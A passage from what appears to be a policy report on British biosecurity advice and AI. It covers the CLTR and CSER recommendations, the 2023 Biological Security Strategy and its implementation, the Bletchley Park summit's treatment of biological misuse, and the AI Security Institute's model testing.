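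CLTR gave two reasons for not asking for regulation straight away. First, nobody understood the risks or the possible safeguards well enough to decide what a law should cover. The three measures would provide some of that understanding and build things that a later law would need. Second, regulation might hinder useful research, since scientists use these tools widely. Rose told the Lords much the same, but added that the risks might eventually justify regulation. Piers Millett, who gave evidence alongside her, thought voluntary measures were a way of learning what future rules should contain.

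*From Turing to Tomorrow* (July 2025), a paper on British AI regulation, describes a proposal to move faster by identifying the riskiest tools, making their developers assess them, and allowing only researchers with relevant expertise unrestricted access. But the paper suggests that governments might do better to begin with CLTR's literature reviews and voluntary guidelines. CLTR had presented these as a starting point a year earlier, which suggests that the guidelines were progressing slowly.

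The best argument against waiting is that open release is permanent. If a company releases a chatbot that turns out to be too helpful, it can usually change the model or switch it off. A biological tool that thousands of people have downloaded will stay in circulation. More such tools are released during each year of study, and no future law can recall them.

However, Britain makes only a small part of that stock. Of the 103 protein engineering models whose country of origin Manlangit and colleagues could identify, 11 came from British institutions and 42 from American ones. A strict British law would not have covered most of the field, and in 2024 its drafters would have had little idea which tools to name. CLTR's order of work was sensible at the time, but the case for it has weakened. The index has since narrowed the problem to a fairly short list, and a voluntary guideline for developers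 would not have been hard to write in two years.

### Cambridge's horizon scans

CSER's researchers have helped to run horizon scans, a different kind of assessment in which experts look for developments that few people have noticed yet. The first on bioengineering, *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle and colleagues, 2017), narrowed 70 issues to 20. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp and colleagues) repeated the exercise with 38 participants from a wider range of countries and also listed 20 issues.

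Both scans used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give their opinions privately, discuss them and then give them privately again. Participants first send in short descriptions of developments they think deserve attention. Everyone scores the full list, and the organisers drop the lowest-scoring issues. The participants look into the remaining issues, debate them together and score them again to decide the final list. In 2017 the group was looking for issues that were emerging, could have a global impact and were not well known outside the field.

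Suppose a botanist proposes houseplants that glow in the dark. In the first round, other people score the idea highly because they have never heard of it. During the discussion, someone mentions that a garden centre near her already sells them. The novelty scores fall in the second round, and the idea drops off the list. Private scoring lets a junior researcher mark down a famous professor's favourite without awkwardness, while the discussion lets one well-informed person correct everybody else.

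The scans covered far more than weapons, and AI was a small part of them. The 2020 list included crops for changing climates, the growing role of philanthropists in funding science, and the malicious use of chemicals that act on the brain. Some entries now look well chosen. In 2017 the experts picked out automated tools for biological design and the problems with managing biological risks through lists of named organisms. Sandbrink made a similar point about lists six years later, in connection with AI. A few good choices don't prove that the method predicts well, though. Testing that would require checking all 40 entries and looking for important developments that both groups missed.

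A scan is better than the index at finding problems that nobody has categorised yet, because participants can propose anything. It is much less useful to a minister who needs to know how serious a problem is. The list favours novelty, so a serious danger that everyone already knows about can score poorly, and a high ranking doesn't mean that an event is likely. The result also depends on who takes part. Millett took part in both scans and Nelson in the second.

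### From capability to the chance of an attack

The index also depends on expert opinion, although its colours look more objective than a vote. Assessors must judge how much a given capability would help a hypothetical attacker, and there is no record of AI-assisted biological attacks to check their judgements against. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Frosst, Hooker and co-authors, 2024) criticised existing studies as "nascent, often speculative in nature", or weak in method and transparency. It concluded from the literature that the chatbots and biological tools of the time posed no immediate risk. That conclusion predates the index and the trials with novices that AISI reported in 2025, but the criticism of method still applies to any score that nobody can test.

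The index also leaves out motive, so a tool could deserve its Red rating without ever being used to hurt anyone. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, says that most people don't want to be terrorists. Those who do seldom have the biological expertise or the resources.

The rarity of skilled attackers offers limited reassurance, because AI might make them more common. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that many people may have the motive for mass killing and lack only the ability, so if an easy method existed, one of them would eventually use it. His argument depends on how many such people there are and what share of them AI would enable to build a working weapon. Neither the index nor a chatbot's score on a biology exam measures these quantities.

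GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* notes that models are improving markedly on biological tests, but that the meaning of the results for society "remains unclear". Its author tried to estimate the danger directly, giving low, middle and high figures for how many people a year would die in epidemics started by lone attackers. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting competitions, then gave their own figures. Ministers can weigh an estimate of deaths against the cost of a policy more easily than they can a colour-coded risk rating. The figures are still judgements, but the method makes each expert state how unsure they are.

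In the index, CLTR and RAND recommend that future assessments add cost-benefit analysis and threat modelling, which means working out who might attack and how. Think tanks can do cost-benefit analysis with public information, but for threat modelling they would need to know what extremists and hostile states want. Intelligence services hold most of that evidence and rarely share it outside government.

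## Advising on the UK Biological Security Strategy

The Biological Security Strategy (BSS) is the British government's main plan for dealing with all biological threats. Advisers in Cambridge and London spent several years telling officials what it should include. The government has since acted on a fair number of their recommendations, but it is much harder to show that it did so because of their advice.

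### From the first strategy to the second

Theresa May's Conservative government published the first strategy in July 2018. It described departments' existing work in one place, under four headings that its successor kept: understand, prevent, detect and respond. The serious risks it listed included pandemic flu, drug-resistant infections, plant diseases, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks.

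Covid reached Britain eighteen months later. In December 2020, Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, a group of MPs and peers, published a report on biosecurity. The committee wanted a national centre to bring together expertise on the full range of biological risks. Boris Johnson's Conservative government rejected the idea in March 2021. That month it also published a wider review of defence and foreign policy, in which it promised to refresh the 2018 strategy. According to the UK Government's later account, the review also described a successful chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack by a terrorist group as likely by 2030.

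In June 2021, CLTR again called for a national centre in its report *Future Proof*. Ministers had already promised a new strategy, so the report can't have prompted it, but was published early enough to affect the strategy's contents.

Johnson was still Prime Minister in March 2022, when a Cambridge-led group answered the Cabinet Office's call for evidence. Hobson, Sundaram and colleagues (2022), in *Submission of Evidence to The Cabinet Office Enquiry on The Biological Security*, supported a central body but wanted a different kind. The committee had mainly been interested in safety standards, risk assessment and disease surveillance, and CLTR in preparing for large-scale threats. The eleven Cambridge authors, who included researchers from Bath, Bradford and London Metropolitan universities, cared more about who would take part. Their body would have five parts:

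- a steering committee
- a small administrative staff to write and circulate reports
- a working group on the strategy itself
- further working groups on new technologies
- an office for dealing with industry and researchers

It would start by writing policy on how to check research projects for possible misuse, from the first idea to the finished product. It would also bring more academics and civil society groups into policymaking, and improve the teaching of biosecurity. Hobson and colleagues cited a criticism in a World Health Organization draft that working scientists often don't realise their research could cause harm. They admitted that many small projects had confirmed this but no large survey had. They also warned that reaching Britain's many thousands of life scientists would take far more money than anyone had planned to spend.

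They wanted outsiders to review how well the 2018 strategy had worked, and told the Cabinet Office that they intended to do one themselves that year. This was eight months before ChatGPT was released, and they mentioned AI only in passing, in a quoted list of fields that are converging with biology.

### The strategy of June 2023

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published the new strategy on 12 June 2023, with a foreword by the Deputy Prime Minister, Oliver Dowden. It aims to make Britain resilient to a range of biological threats by 2030 and a world leader in "responsible innovation", which roughly means developing biotechnology without creating new dangers. Its four pillars contain 15 outcomes, and at least one department or agency is in charge of each.

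| Pillar | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| Understand | A live "Biothreats Radar" for officials; better data sharing; a public information campaign; regular exercises |
| Prevent | Leadership in responsible innovation; keeping biological weapons from states and terrorists; less spread of disease and pests; a secure border |
| Detect | A national surveillance network; faster roll-out of diagnostic tests; better microbial forensics (tracing a germ to its source) |
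| Respond | A coordinated international response; tested plans; vaccines and treatments within 100 days; decontamination of affected sites |

The press announcement put spending at £1.5 billion a year. That figure is not in the body of the strategy, and Rose and colleagues could not tell whether any of the money was new. The strategy covers areas ranging from vaccine research to checks on imported plants, so departments may well have been spending most of this money already.

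### AI in the strategy

Most of the strategy's references to AI are enthusiastic. Ministers counted 24 British AI "unicorns", or private companies valued at more than $1 billion, with a combined value of $207 billion. They expected machine learning to help with new drugs and vaccines, and listed AI among the skills Britain's biosecurity workforce might need. Even the chapter on risks reports that companies using AI to discover drugs had 18 products in clinical trials by October 2022, up from none in 2020. A case study praises AlphaFold and mentions that DeepMind consulted more than 30 experts before releasing it.

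The UK Biological Security Strategy warns about AI in a single sentence, in paragraph 47. The sentence links the combination of biology with robotics, machine learning and AI to automated biology, and therefore to "new cyberbiosecurity risk". That term generally refers to threats, such as hacking, to biological data and computer-controlled laboratory equipment. The previous paragraph warns that more people can now do high-risk research cheaply, and that someone could misuse DNA synthesis to build a pathogen, but it does not connect either danger to AI. The strategy does not mention chatbots, although ChatGPT had been available for more than six months by the time it was published. None of the commitments under "prevent" is about the misuse of AI.

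AI misuse was not one of the strategy's original commitments, but it became part of the strategy's work after publication. Keir Starmer's Labour government published the first implementation report in July 2025. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025) lists among the strategy's achievements a permanent team (the one at AISI) to evaluate how advanced AI could assist chemical and biological misuse. A year later, still under Starmer, the UK Government warned that new technologies were giving more people the skills for dangerous research, and that attackers might corrupt the data used to train biological AI. It also planned to look at options for legislation.

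### What happened to the advice

The table compares eight recommendations with the strategy and with the government's own account of what it did next. In June 2023, Rose and colleagues listed the recommendations from their organisations that they thought the strategy reflected, and the rows marked CLTR rely on that list. Because the list leaves out advice that officials ignored, it may make CLTR's record look better than it was. The Cambridge rows come from the original submission and include some failures.

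| Recommendation | Strategy, June 2023 | Report of July 2025 | Report of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A national body to coordinate biosecurity (Cambridge, CLTR) | A coordination unit in the Cabinet Office | Taskforce of officials and outside experts at work | £1.83 billion for "National Biosecurity Centres", which are laboratories |
| Clear leadership and accountability (CLTR) | A lead minister and a senior official in charge; yearly reports to Parliament | Minister in post; group of directors general set up | Directors general meet every quarter |
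| Outside scrutiny of the government's work (CLTR) | An external advisory board on chemical, biological and radiological risks | Group of departments' chief scientific advisers set up; no mention of the board | Chief scientific advisers meet every quarter; no mention of the board |
| A standing forum for outside experts (CLTR, Cambridge) | A Biosecurity Leadership Council | Six meetings held, under a new name | A second group of members |
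| Detection of unknown germs as well as known ones (CLTR) | A National Biosurveillance Network | Pilots complete; rapid genetic tests to spread from 10 NHS trusts to "up to 30" | 18 NHS sites in the network; 30 is the aim for next year |
| Regular exercises, with someone responsible for fixing the weaknesses (CLTR) | Regular exercises; central collection of lessons | Small exercises held; a large one planned | Exercise Pegasus held; findings due in winter 2026 |
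| Regular horizon scans with outside experts (Cambridge) | A yearly forecast of long-term trends, with a public version where possible | Advisory panel to help with horizon scanning; no mention of the forecast | Much the same |
| Biosecurity education for scientists (Cambridge) | Promotion of existing guidance and codes of conduct | No national programme | New statement for publicly funded researchers on misuse; no national programme |

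The first row could easily mislead because the several National Biosecurity Centres Britain is getting are laboratories. They are at places like Weybridge, where government scientists study animal diseases, and Porton Down, the defence research site. The Joint Committee, CLTR and the Cambridge group had all wanted a body to coordinate policy. The Cabinet Office unit comes closest, but it lacks the kind of public role for universities and civil society that Hobson and colleagues designed.

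The missing board matters more. Rose and colleagues were "especially delighted" by it because it would let outsiders check the government's work. The chief scientific advisers, however good, work for the departments whose plans they are checking. The government keeps some of its biosecurity work secret, so the board may exist, but hiding it would be odd when the reports describe so many other committees.

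No independent body has checked the last two columns. In 2026 the government claimed progress on all 15 outcomes and expected to meet every medium-term commitment by 2028. Some of the targets are easy to meet. For example, 18 hospital sites are enough to meet a target of "up to 30".

### Testing for influence

When the government adopts a policy that an organisation recommended, it may have done so for other reasons. An organisation's claim to have influenced the UK Biological Security Strategy is stronger if it gave its advice before the government had decided, if the advice was specific and the strategy matches it closely, if nobody else was recommending the same thing, and if the government credits the organisation with the idea.

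The advice usually came before the policy. CLTR and the Cambridge group had made their main proposals by March 2022, more than a year before the strategy came out, but they were not always the first to make them. The Joint Committee proposed a national centre before CLTR did, and the government had started some of the surveillance work during covid, when it tested sewage from more than 300 treatment works for the virus.

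The strategy's external board is the closest match to CLTR's recommendations. In *Future Proof*, CLTR recommended what risk managers call the "three lines of defence", in which the people who run an activity manage its risks, a second group oversees them, and independent auditors check both. Rose and colleagues saw the board as the third line. But the strategy doesn't use CLTR's phrase, and British departments often appoint outside boards. The other matches are looser. Almost anyone writing a plan after covid would have included better surveillance and more exercises.

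Others often asked for the same things. The strategy cites the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, on learning lessons from exercises. The idea of a Biosecurity Leadership Council also had a precedent in the Synthetic Biology Leadership Council, which FHI's researchers advised.

Officials have not confirmed that these organisations influenced the strategy itself. Its main text names neither CLTR nor CSER. It names IBBIS, Piers Millett's organisation, as a partner in promoting better standards, which shows that officials knew and valued its work but doesn't credit it with any particular policy. The clearest official acknowledgement of outside advice concerns the Leadership Council, which was set up after the strategy came out.

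On these tests, the advisers probably strengthened the strategy's parts on leadership and scrutiny, but no commitment would clearly be missing without them. Their most distinctive proposals were the least successful. The government adopted most of the popular ideas, but not the Cambridge group's proposals for a five-part body, an outside review of the 2018 strategy or a national education programme.

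The tests are probably too strict, because advice can have an effect that nobody can later prove. Ministers rarely thank a think tank in an official document, and CLTR and CSER also talked to the officials writing the strategy at private roundtables. An adviser who persuades an official to move a paragraph or drop a bad idea leaves no public record. Several groups asking for the same thing may also succeed where one would have failed, though none of them could then prove that it made the difference. These possibilities make the extent of the advisers' influence uncertain, but they aren't evidence that it was large.

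### The advisers' criticisms

Rose and colleagues published their response within days of the strategy. Apart from their doubts about the £1.5 billion, they had four main criticisms:

- **Too few milestones.** The strategy sorted its commitments into short, medium and long term, but Rose and colleagues wanted measurable targets for each outcome by September 2023. They pointed to a 2021 update on the 100 Days Mission, an international plan to have vaccines, tests and treatments ready within 100 days of a new pandemic threat. It gave each recommendation a named lead and dates for specific actions.
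- **Too little on regulation.** The government wanted to lead the world in responsible innovation but had barely explained what rules it would apply at home. Rose and colleagues suggested a formal commitment to consider regulating DNA orders.
- **No way of finding experts.** Many outcomes depended on outside expertise, but the strategy mostly pointed to committees that already existed.
- **A gap in the response plans.** Vaccines take time even when everything goes well. Rose and colleagues wanted better evidence on when to use other measures, and how much good they do.

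The government has dealt with some of this. It created an internal system for measuring progress on each outcome, and both implementation reports list aims for the following twelve months. In 2026 it launched a £2 million innovation competition with three challenges, one of which is about protection that doesn't depend on drugs. It chose voluntary guidance for DNA orders, and in July 2026 it was still deciding whether to make it law.

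It also reviewed all its biosecurity spending and set priorities up to 2030, but neither implementation report gives a total to compare with the £1.5 billion. Rose and colleagues had called the money an insurance policy and cited the strategy's estimate that covid would cost the government £376 billion, about 250 times the announced annual spending.

Rose and colleagues mentioned AI once in this response, in brackets, as an example of how quickly technology was changing. They did not criticise the strategy's thin treatment of AI. CLTR published its report on AI and biological weapons later that year and its detailed recommendations on biological tools in 2024. The response therefore did not warn the government about AI, and the advisers were at most a few months ahead of the government on the subject.

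### The Leadership Council and the advisory panel

In the 2023 strategy, Sunak's government promised a Biosecurity Leadership Council for regular discussion with industry. Universities and companies would help officials agree on security measures that were proportionate to the risk and did not hold back innovation. DSIT set up the council later that year and renamed it the Engineering Biology Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel in January 2025, under Starmer. The new name is more accurate, since the panel only advises, and on just one of the strategy's 15 outcomes.

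Lord Vallance, a minister in Starmer's government, chaired the panel, which draws its members from companies, universities and think tanks. It was meeting quarterly by 2025. According to the UK Government, its discussions helped DSIT settle on five priorities:

- screening orders for synthetic DNA
- the combination of engineering biology with technologies such as AI and automation
- a culture of safe innovation
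- the security of biological data
- horizon scanning

The same report states that DSIT published its voluntary screening guidance "on the recommendation of" the panel. This is the most specific official statement about the outside advisers. It easily passes the fourth test but does less well on the first, because the strategy had mentioned screening as a possible measure before the panel existed. The panel probably helped turn an existing option into a policy.

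CLTR and CSER both had seats on the council. A seat shows that DSIT considered someone worth hearing and gave that person a regular chance to raise problems before officials had made up their minds. The council was set up after the 2023 strategy, so a seat on it isn't evidence of influence on that strategy. If a think tank and a drug company both supported screening, readers can't tell from the guidance which of them persuaded the officials, or whether the officials needed persuading. Departments also choose their own advisers, and may prefer people who already agree with them.

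The council's membership also changes, so an organisation that had an original seat may no longer have one. The UK Government reported in July 2026 that a second group of outside experts had joined, but did not name them.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

In its July 2026 report, the government announced £115 million for defences against threats from AI, including work on the risks from autonomous AI agents and the use of AI to improve biological security. The £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative followed in October, under the government that succeeded Starmer's. The two sums may overlap, so adding them could overstate the total.

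The AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million of public money, fifty times the budget of the innovation competition earlier in the year. The stated value of OpenAI and Anthropic's contribution is up to twice as much as the taxpayer's, but most of it is credits, which probably cost them much less to provide.

The advisers' published work contains no obvious model for the lab. The lab's initial work on outbreaks, vaccines and treatments is closer to the government's own enthusiasm for AI in 2023 than to anything CLTR or CSER had recommended about preventing misuse.

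The companies' role creates a conflict of interest. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models that might help someone make a biological weapon, and they will now supply a public-interest lab that works on defences against biological threats. Researchers who build their work around one company's model may hesitate to publish something embarrassing about it, especially if the company could withdraw the credits. The companies also gain a reputation for helping with a problem that their products may be making worse, which could help them when ministers consider new laws.

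There are reasonable answers to the concern about a conflict of interest. The lab is meant to be independent, and its public funding means it would not have to close if a company left. Scientists who want to use the best models for vaccine research have to get them from the companies that make them. AISI also appears to remain responsible for judging whether those models are safe, so the conflict is less serious than it would be if the companies were helping to fund the body that assesses their models.

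The lab's independence in practice will depend on its contracts and board. It should be free to use rival companies' models and to publish results without a supplier's permission, and people from the two companies shouldn't control its research priorities. If it later tests chatbots for biological risk, as one news report suggested it might, the case for accepting the companies' credits will be much weaker.

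## Biological misuse at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit

Rishi Sunak's government hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to a declaration that listed biotechnology as an area of particular concern. Less than five months earlier, the same government had made no commitment on AI misuse in its Biological Security Strategy.

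### How the agenda took shape

On 5 June 2023, a week before the strategy came out, Matt Clifford said on TalkTV that AI could create biological weapons that would kill many people. Clifford, a technology investor, was advising Sunak on a new AI taskforce. The Irish Times' *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) reported that he called even the short-term risks "pretty scary". He also claimed that people could already use AI to create "new recipes for bio weapons", according to the IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister's adviser warns*. He later said that headlines about AI killing many humans within two years did not reflect his views.

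Sunak announced the summit that month. He chose Clifford and Jonathan Black, a former deputy national security adviser, as his two representatives for it. In early September they began talks with other governments and with leading AI companies, while the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, met civil society groups.

The UK government published its plan for the summit, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), on 25 September. The plan limited discussion mostly to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best then available. Its two priorities were misuse, with biological and cyber-attacks as the first examples, and loss of control, in which advanced systems stop acting as people intend. It also covered a few dangerous specialised systems, so delegates could discuss AI-enabled biological tools as well as chatbots.

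Anonymous press briefings fit this plan. The Week's *Use of AI to create bioweapons, weapons of mass destruction* (2023) relayed a Guardian report that some people around Sunak expected AI to become powerful enough to help individuals make bioweapons. They imagined a terrorist using AI for the science and a robotic laboratory for the practical work, with no human checks on either. A news report carried by Nordot adds that officials were alarmed by a drug-design program that had suggested thousands of potentially lethal molecules.

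In October the government held four official events with outside bodies, including one at the Royal Society on AI risks across the sciences. Sunak's advisers visited China, the EU and the United States to agree a joint statement, according to Computing's *Government trying to formalise AI risks before November summit*. Negotiators had therefore probably settled most of the declaration before the delegates arrived.

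### The papers and the Prime Minister's speech

Sunak gave a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October, and the government released three papers to go with it. The longest, *Frontier AI*, was a discussion paper for the summit. It covers harms to society first, then misuse, and the part on misuse begins with biology and chemistry.

The paper reported that experts disagreed about the size of the risk, and judged that the effect of existing systems on biological and chemical security was "still limited". It also said that nobody knew whether a chatbot helped more than a web search, because the available studies had not compared the two.

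The footnotes give some idea of where officials got their information. Six of the sixteen on biology and chemistry cite a then-unpublished report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, so officials had presumably seen a draft. They took their definition of biological design tools from a paper by Sandbrink, the Oxford researcher. None of the sixteen footnotes cites Rose and Nelson's 2023 report for CLTR.

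Eight people reviewed the discussion paper, nearly all of them specialists in AI or security. They included Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who worried about losing control of AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. Another reviewer, Sara Hooker, later co-wrote *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which found the evidence for biological risk from AI weak.

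The second paper, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, drew partly on intelligence assessments. It rated digital threats such as fraud and hacking as the most likely and most damaging until 2025. Help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons came last in its list of six significant risks. Attackers would still need materials, equipment and tacit knowledge, though these barriers were falling. The need for physical supplies would "almost certainly" (a probability of at least 95% on the government's scale) continue to hold back sophisticated attacks.

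In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) listed the dangers in a different order from the intelligence assessment. He said the papers gave a "stark warning", then began with the danger that AI could make chemical or biological weapons easier to build, followed by terrorism, cyber-attacks and fraud. A Prime Minister may reasonably start with the worst outcome rather than the most likely one, but his listeners could easily have concluded that the assessment also put weapons first.

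He also said that people didn't need to be "losing sleep" over one of the risks. Computer Weekly reported this as a comment on AI risks in general, but in the speech it follows a passage about humanity losing control of AI. He gave no similar reassurance about biological weapons.

### What the delegates agreed

François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister, chaired the roundtable on misuse, one of eight on the summit's first day. According to the UK government's summary of the discussions, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the participants concluded that GPT-4 and similar models made it "slightly easier" for unsophisticated attackers to carry out cyber-attacks or design biological or chemical weapons. They expected the danger to grow as models improved and more people got access to them. Companies had introduced some safeguards, but the participants wanted governments to act too,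 especially on testing.

The claim of "slightly easier" goes further than the discussion paper, which left open whether chatbots improved on a web search. The summary gives no evidence for it. According to a statement to the UK Parliament, delegates had seen demonstrations by the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, and these may have influenced them. The studies that Rose described to the Lords the following April gave the claim little support.

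Participants in a separate roundtable, on unexpected advances in AI, were particularly worried about the misuse of openly released models, which nobody can recall.

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) mentions biotechnology in only one sentence, which begins "We are especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology" and goes on to mention disinformation. "Such risks" refers to deliberate misuse and AI systems that do not do what people intend. The declaration does not contain the word "weapon".

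The signatories promised to study AI risks together and to develop national policies, including better tests, but they promised nothing specific to biology. The vagueness probably helped China, the United States and 26 other countries agree on the text, but it also meant that a country could keep its promises without doing anything about biological weapons.

### Who put biology on the agenda

Ministers and their officials made the final choice. They wrote the plan, and Sunak defended it in public. It is unclear who persuaded them, since the public record does not show who first suggested biology.

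The AI companies had a chance to influence the government's plan, because Clifford and Black started talking to them weeks before it was published. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had also publicly warned American lawmakers that AI might enable large-scale bioterrorism within two years, as Esvelt and Mueller recounted after the summit in *Brussels should know AI-assisted bioterrorism is a risk worth considering*. Sunak said that leaders had to take the risks seriously when so many of the biggest developers were warning about them. His statement is the best evidence of the companies' influence, although he was talking about AI risks generally and may have cited the companies to support a decision he had already made.

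Some campaigners suspected a hidden motive. The Citizens, a journalism non-profit, reported in Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) that two founders of DeepMind had invested in Clifford's company, and that other members of the Frontier AI Taskforce had received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that takes extreme risks seriously. DSIT did not respond when The Citizens asked how its conflict-of-interest rules would work in practice. But the article does not mention biology, or any member arguing for a particular topic.

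The influence of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is easier to document on other subjects. Its *Reflections on the AI summit and fringe events* reports that CLTR helped with a government paper on safety practices for AI companies, mainly on how they should share information and manage risk. CLTR's biosecurity specialists, Nelson and Rose, took part in a workshop run by DSIT and the Royal Society. Nelson also spoke about AI and biotechnology at the AI Fringe, a series of public events held around the summit.

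Jess Whittlestone, CLTR's head of AI policy, attended the summit's first day and took a secondment to DSIT for one day a week. CLTR announced the secondment only after the summit and described the job as advising on regulation, so the secondment is not evidence that she influenced the agenda published in September.

The timing suggests that the idea reached the summit through Sunak's AI advisers rather than the officials responsible for biosecurity. Clifford was talking about bioweapons in the same month that those officials published a strategy with almost nothing on the subject. The security side of government was probably receptive, since the 2021 defence review had called a successful terrorist CBRN attack likely by 2030.

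Even this account leaves some doubt about how much biology mattered to the organisers. When Clifford explained the choice of priorities after the summit, in *What does the future of AI look like*, he illustrated misuse with cyber-attacks. The government also consulted widely, and the third paper published with the speech, from the Government Office for Science (2023), drew on more than 50 experts. With so many people involved, biology may not have needed any one person to argue for it.

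### The objection about present harms

Many researchers thought the government had chosen the wrong risks. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute complained in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on outcomes of UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the outcomes felt like "a step in the wrong direction". Over the previous decade, researchers had intensively studied the harms of existing AI, such as unfair decisions, and had developed ways to deal with them. In his view, a summit about extinction, cybersecurity and terrorism ignored that work and gave governments an excuse to delay regulation.

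A related complaint was about the companies' interests. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reports that Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, had already called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" that exempted existing products from regulation. A company might well prefer to debate what its future models could do, since that draws attention away from the effects of its current ones.

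The organisers replied in the plan they published before the summit. They accepted that bias, misinformation and job losses were serious, but thought other forums, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, were better placed to handle them. Britain was dealing with them at home through its white paper on AI regulation. The summit was meant to fill a gap rather than repeat this work. The organisers also gave one roundtable to harms to society, and its participants described some of these harms as an existential threat to democracy and human rights.

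The reply makes sense for a two-day meeting of about 100 people but is less convincing as an account of British policy, because Sunak said in his speech that Britain would not "rush to regulate". He also promised that the new AI Safety Institute would examine everything from bias to the most extreme risks, but the government dropped bias from the institute's work in February 2025, roughly as the critics had feared.

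Terrorists have already used chemical weapons, and Clifford had described AI-assisted bioweapons as a short-term risk, yet critics often grouped biological misuse with human extinction as a distant, speculative danger. They argued more convincingly that ministers have limited time and should spend more of it on harms with good evidence and known remedies.

Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, defended the summit in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, arguing that it had moved the world forward on AI safety. The disagreement continued after the summit. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts that long-term risks matter, but objects that effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great weight to future generations, receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon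 Valley's ambitions.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced a more specific agreement on biology. Twenty-six nations agreed to work together on risk thresholds for AI systems that could help create biological weapons, according to eWeek, a technology news site. A threshold is a level of danger at which a developer must act. For example, governments might require stronger safeguards once a chatbot doubles the number of novices who can complete a difficult laboratory task. The countries did not set any thresholds in the agreement.

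AI companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. TIME cites this as a sign of their leadership on biological risk, driven by both real concern and fear of legal liability. The companies promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable and to explain how they would keep their models below it. The commitments are voluntary, so each company could choose its own limits.

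Later summits had a broader focus. France's AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025, concentrated more on investment and public benefit. Experts discussed biosecurity at a RAND workshop alongside the summit rather than at the summit itself. Britain declined to sign the summit's final declaration, partly because it thought the text did not adequately address national security. India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, gave more attention to development and access to AI.

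### The International AI Safety Reports

As the summits moved on to other subjects, the International AI Safety Report continued to inform governments about biological risk. Sunak had proposed it in his October 2023 speech, modelling it on the UN's climate panel. The countries at Bletchley supported the idea, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had reviewed the discussion paper, agreed to lead the work. The first full edition came out shortly before the Paris summit and included AI-assisted biological weapons among the risks it covered.

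More than 30 nations supported the second edition, published in February 2026. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* highlighted biological weapons among the report's growing concerns, along with deepfakes and cyber-attacks. According to the report, chatbots can now provide expert-level laboratory instructions. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

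This warning is much stronger than "slightly easier", and it rests on tests that did not exist in 2023. But a company that cannot rule out a danger has not shown that it is real. Bengio's group also found it hard to judge how far practical obstacles, such as getting materials and equipment, still prevent people from turning a chatbot's instructions into a weapon.

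## Testing AI models for biological risk at the UK AI Security Institute

When Britain hosted the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, nobody had good measurements of how much a chatbot would help someone make a biological weapon. The government asked a new research body, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), to produce them. AISI had tested more than 30 AI models by December 2025, although no British law requires companies to submit them.

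### From taskforce to institute

The institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which gave demonstrations to delegates at the Bletchley summit. Sunak's government turned it into the AI Safety Institute that month. According to the institute, eleven countries and several leading companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed at the summit to collaborate on safety tests. The institute reported that by February 2024 it had taken on 23 more researchers and begun testing models before their release.

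The work on biology did not visibly change much after the institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Most of the biology results it published that December came from kinds of test that staff had developed before the renaming.

### Getting access to a model

The institute has to arrange testing with each company. It has voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. It doesn't need permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download.

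Companies receive a second opinion from specialists in return for access. The AI Security Institute argues that state testers can also draw on national security expertise that other testers lack. Companies may also hope that cooperating will make legislation less likely, though that is a guess about their motives.

A voluntary arrangement lets the company decide when testing starts and how long it lasts. Time matters because a model's score depends partly on the software around it and on how well the testers use it. In one of AISI's cyber-security tests, staff spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools they gave a model, and its score rose by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI has also found that letting AI agents use more computing power changes what they appear able to do. A team with only a few days to prepare and run its tests could easily underestimate a model.

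### Choosing what to measure

Before writing questions, testers need a threat model that covers where AI might help. A beginner might need someone to explain a textbook, while a trained biologist might want help running laboratory robots. In May 2024, AISI (2024) divided its questions into basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry and "automating biology", which covered robots and laboratories that people can hire remotely. It wrote some questions in the style of a novice looking for information.

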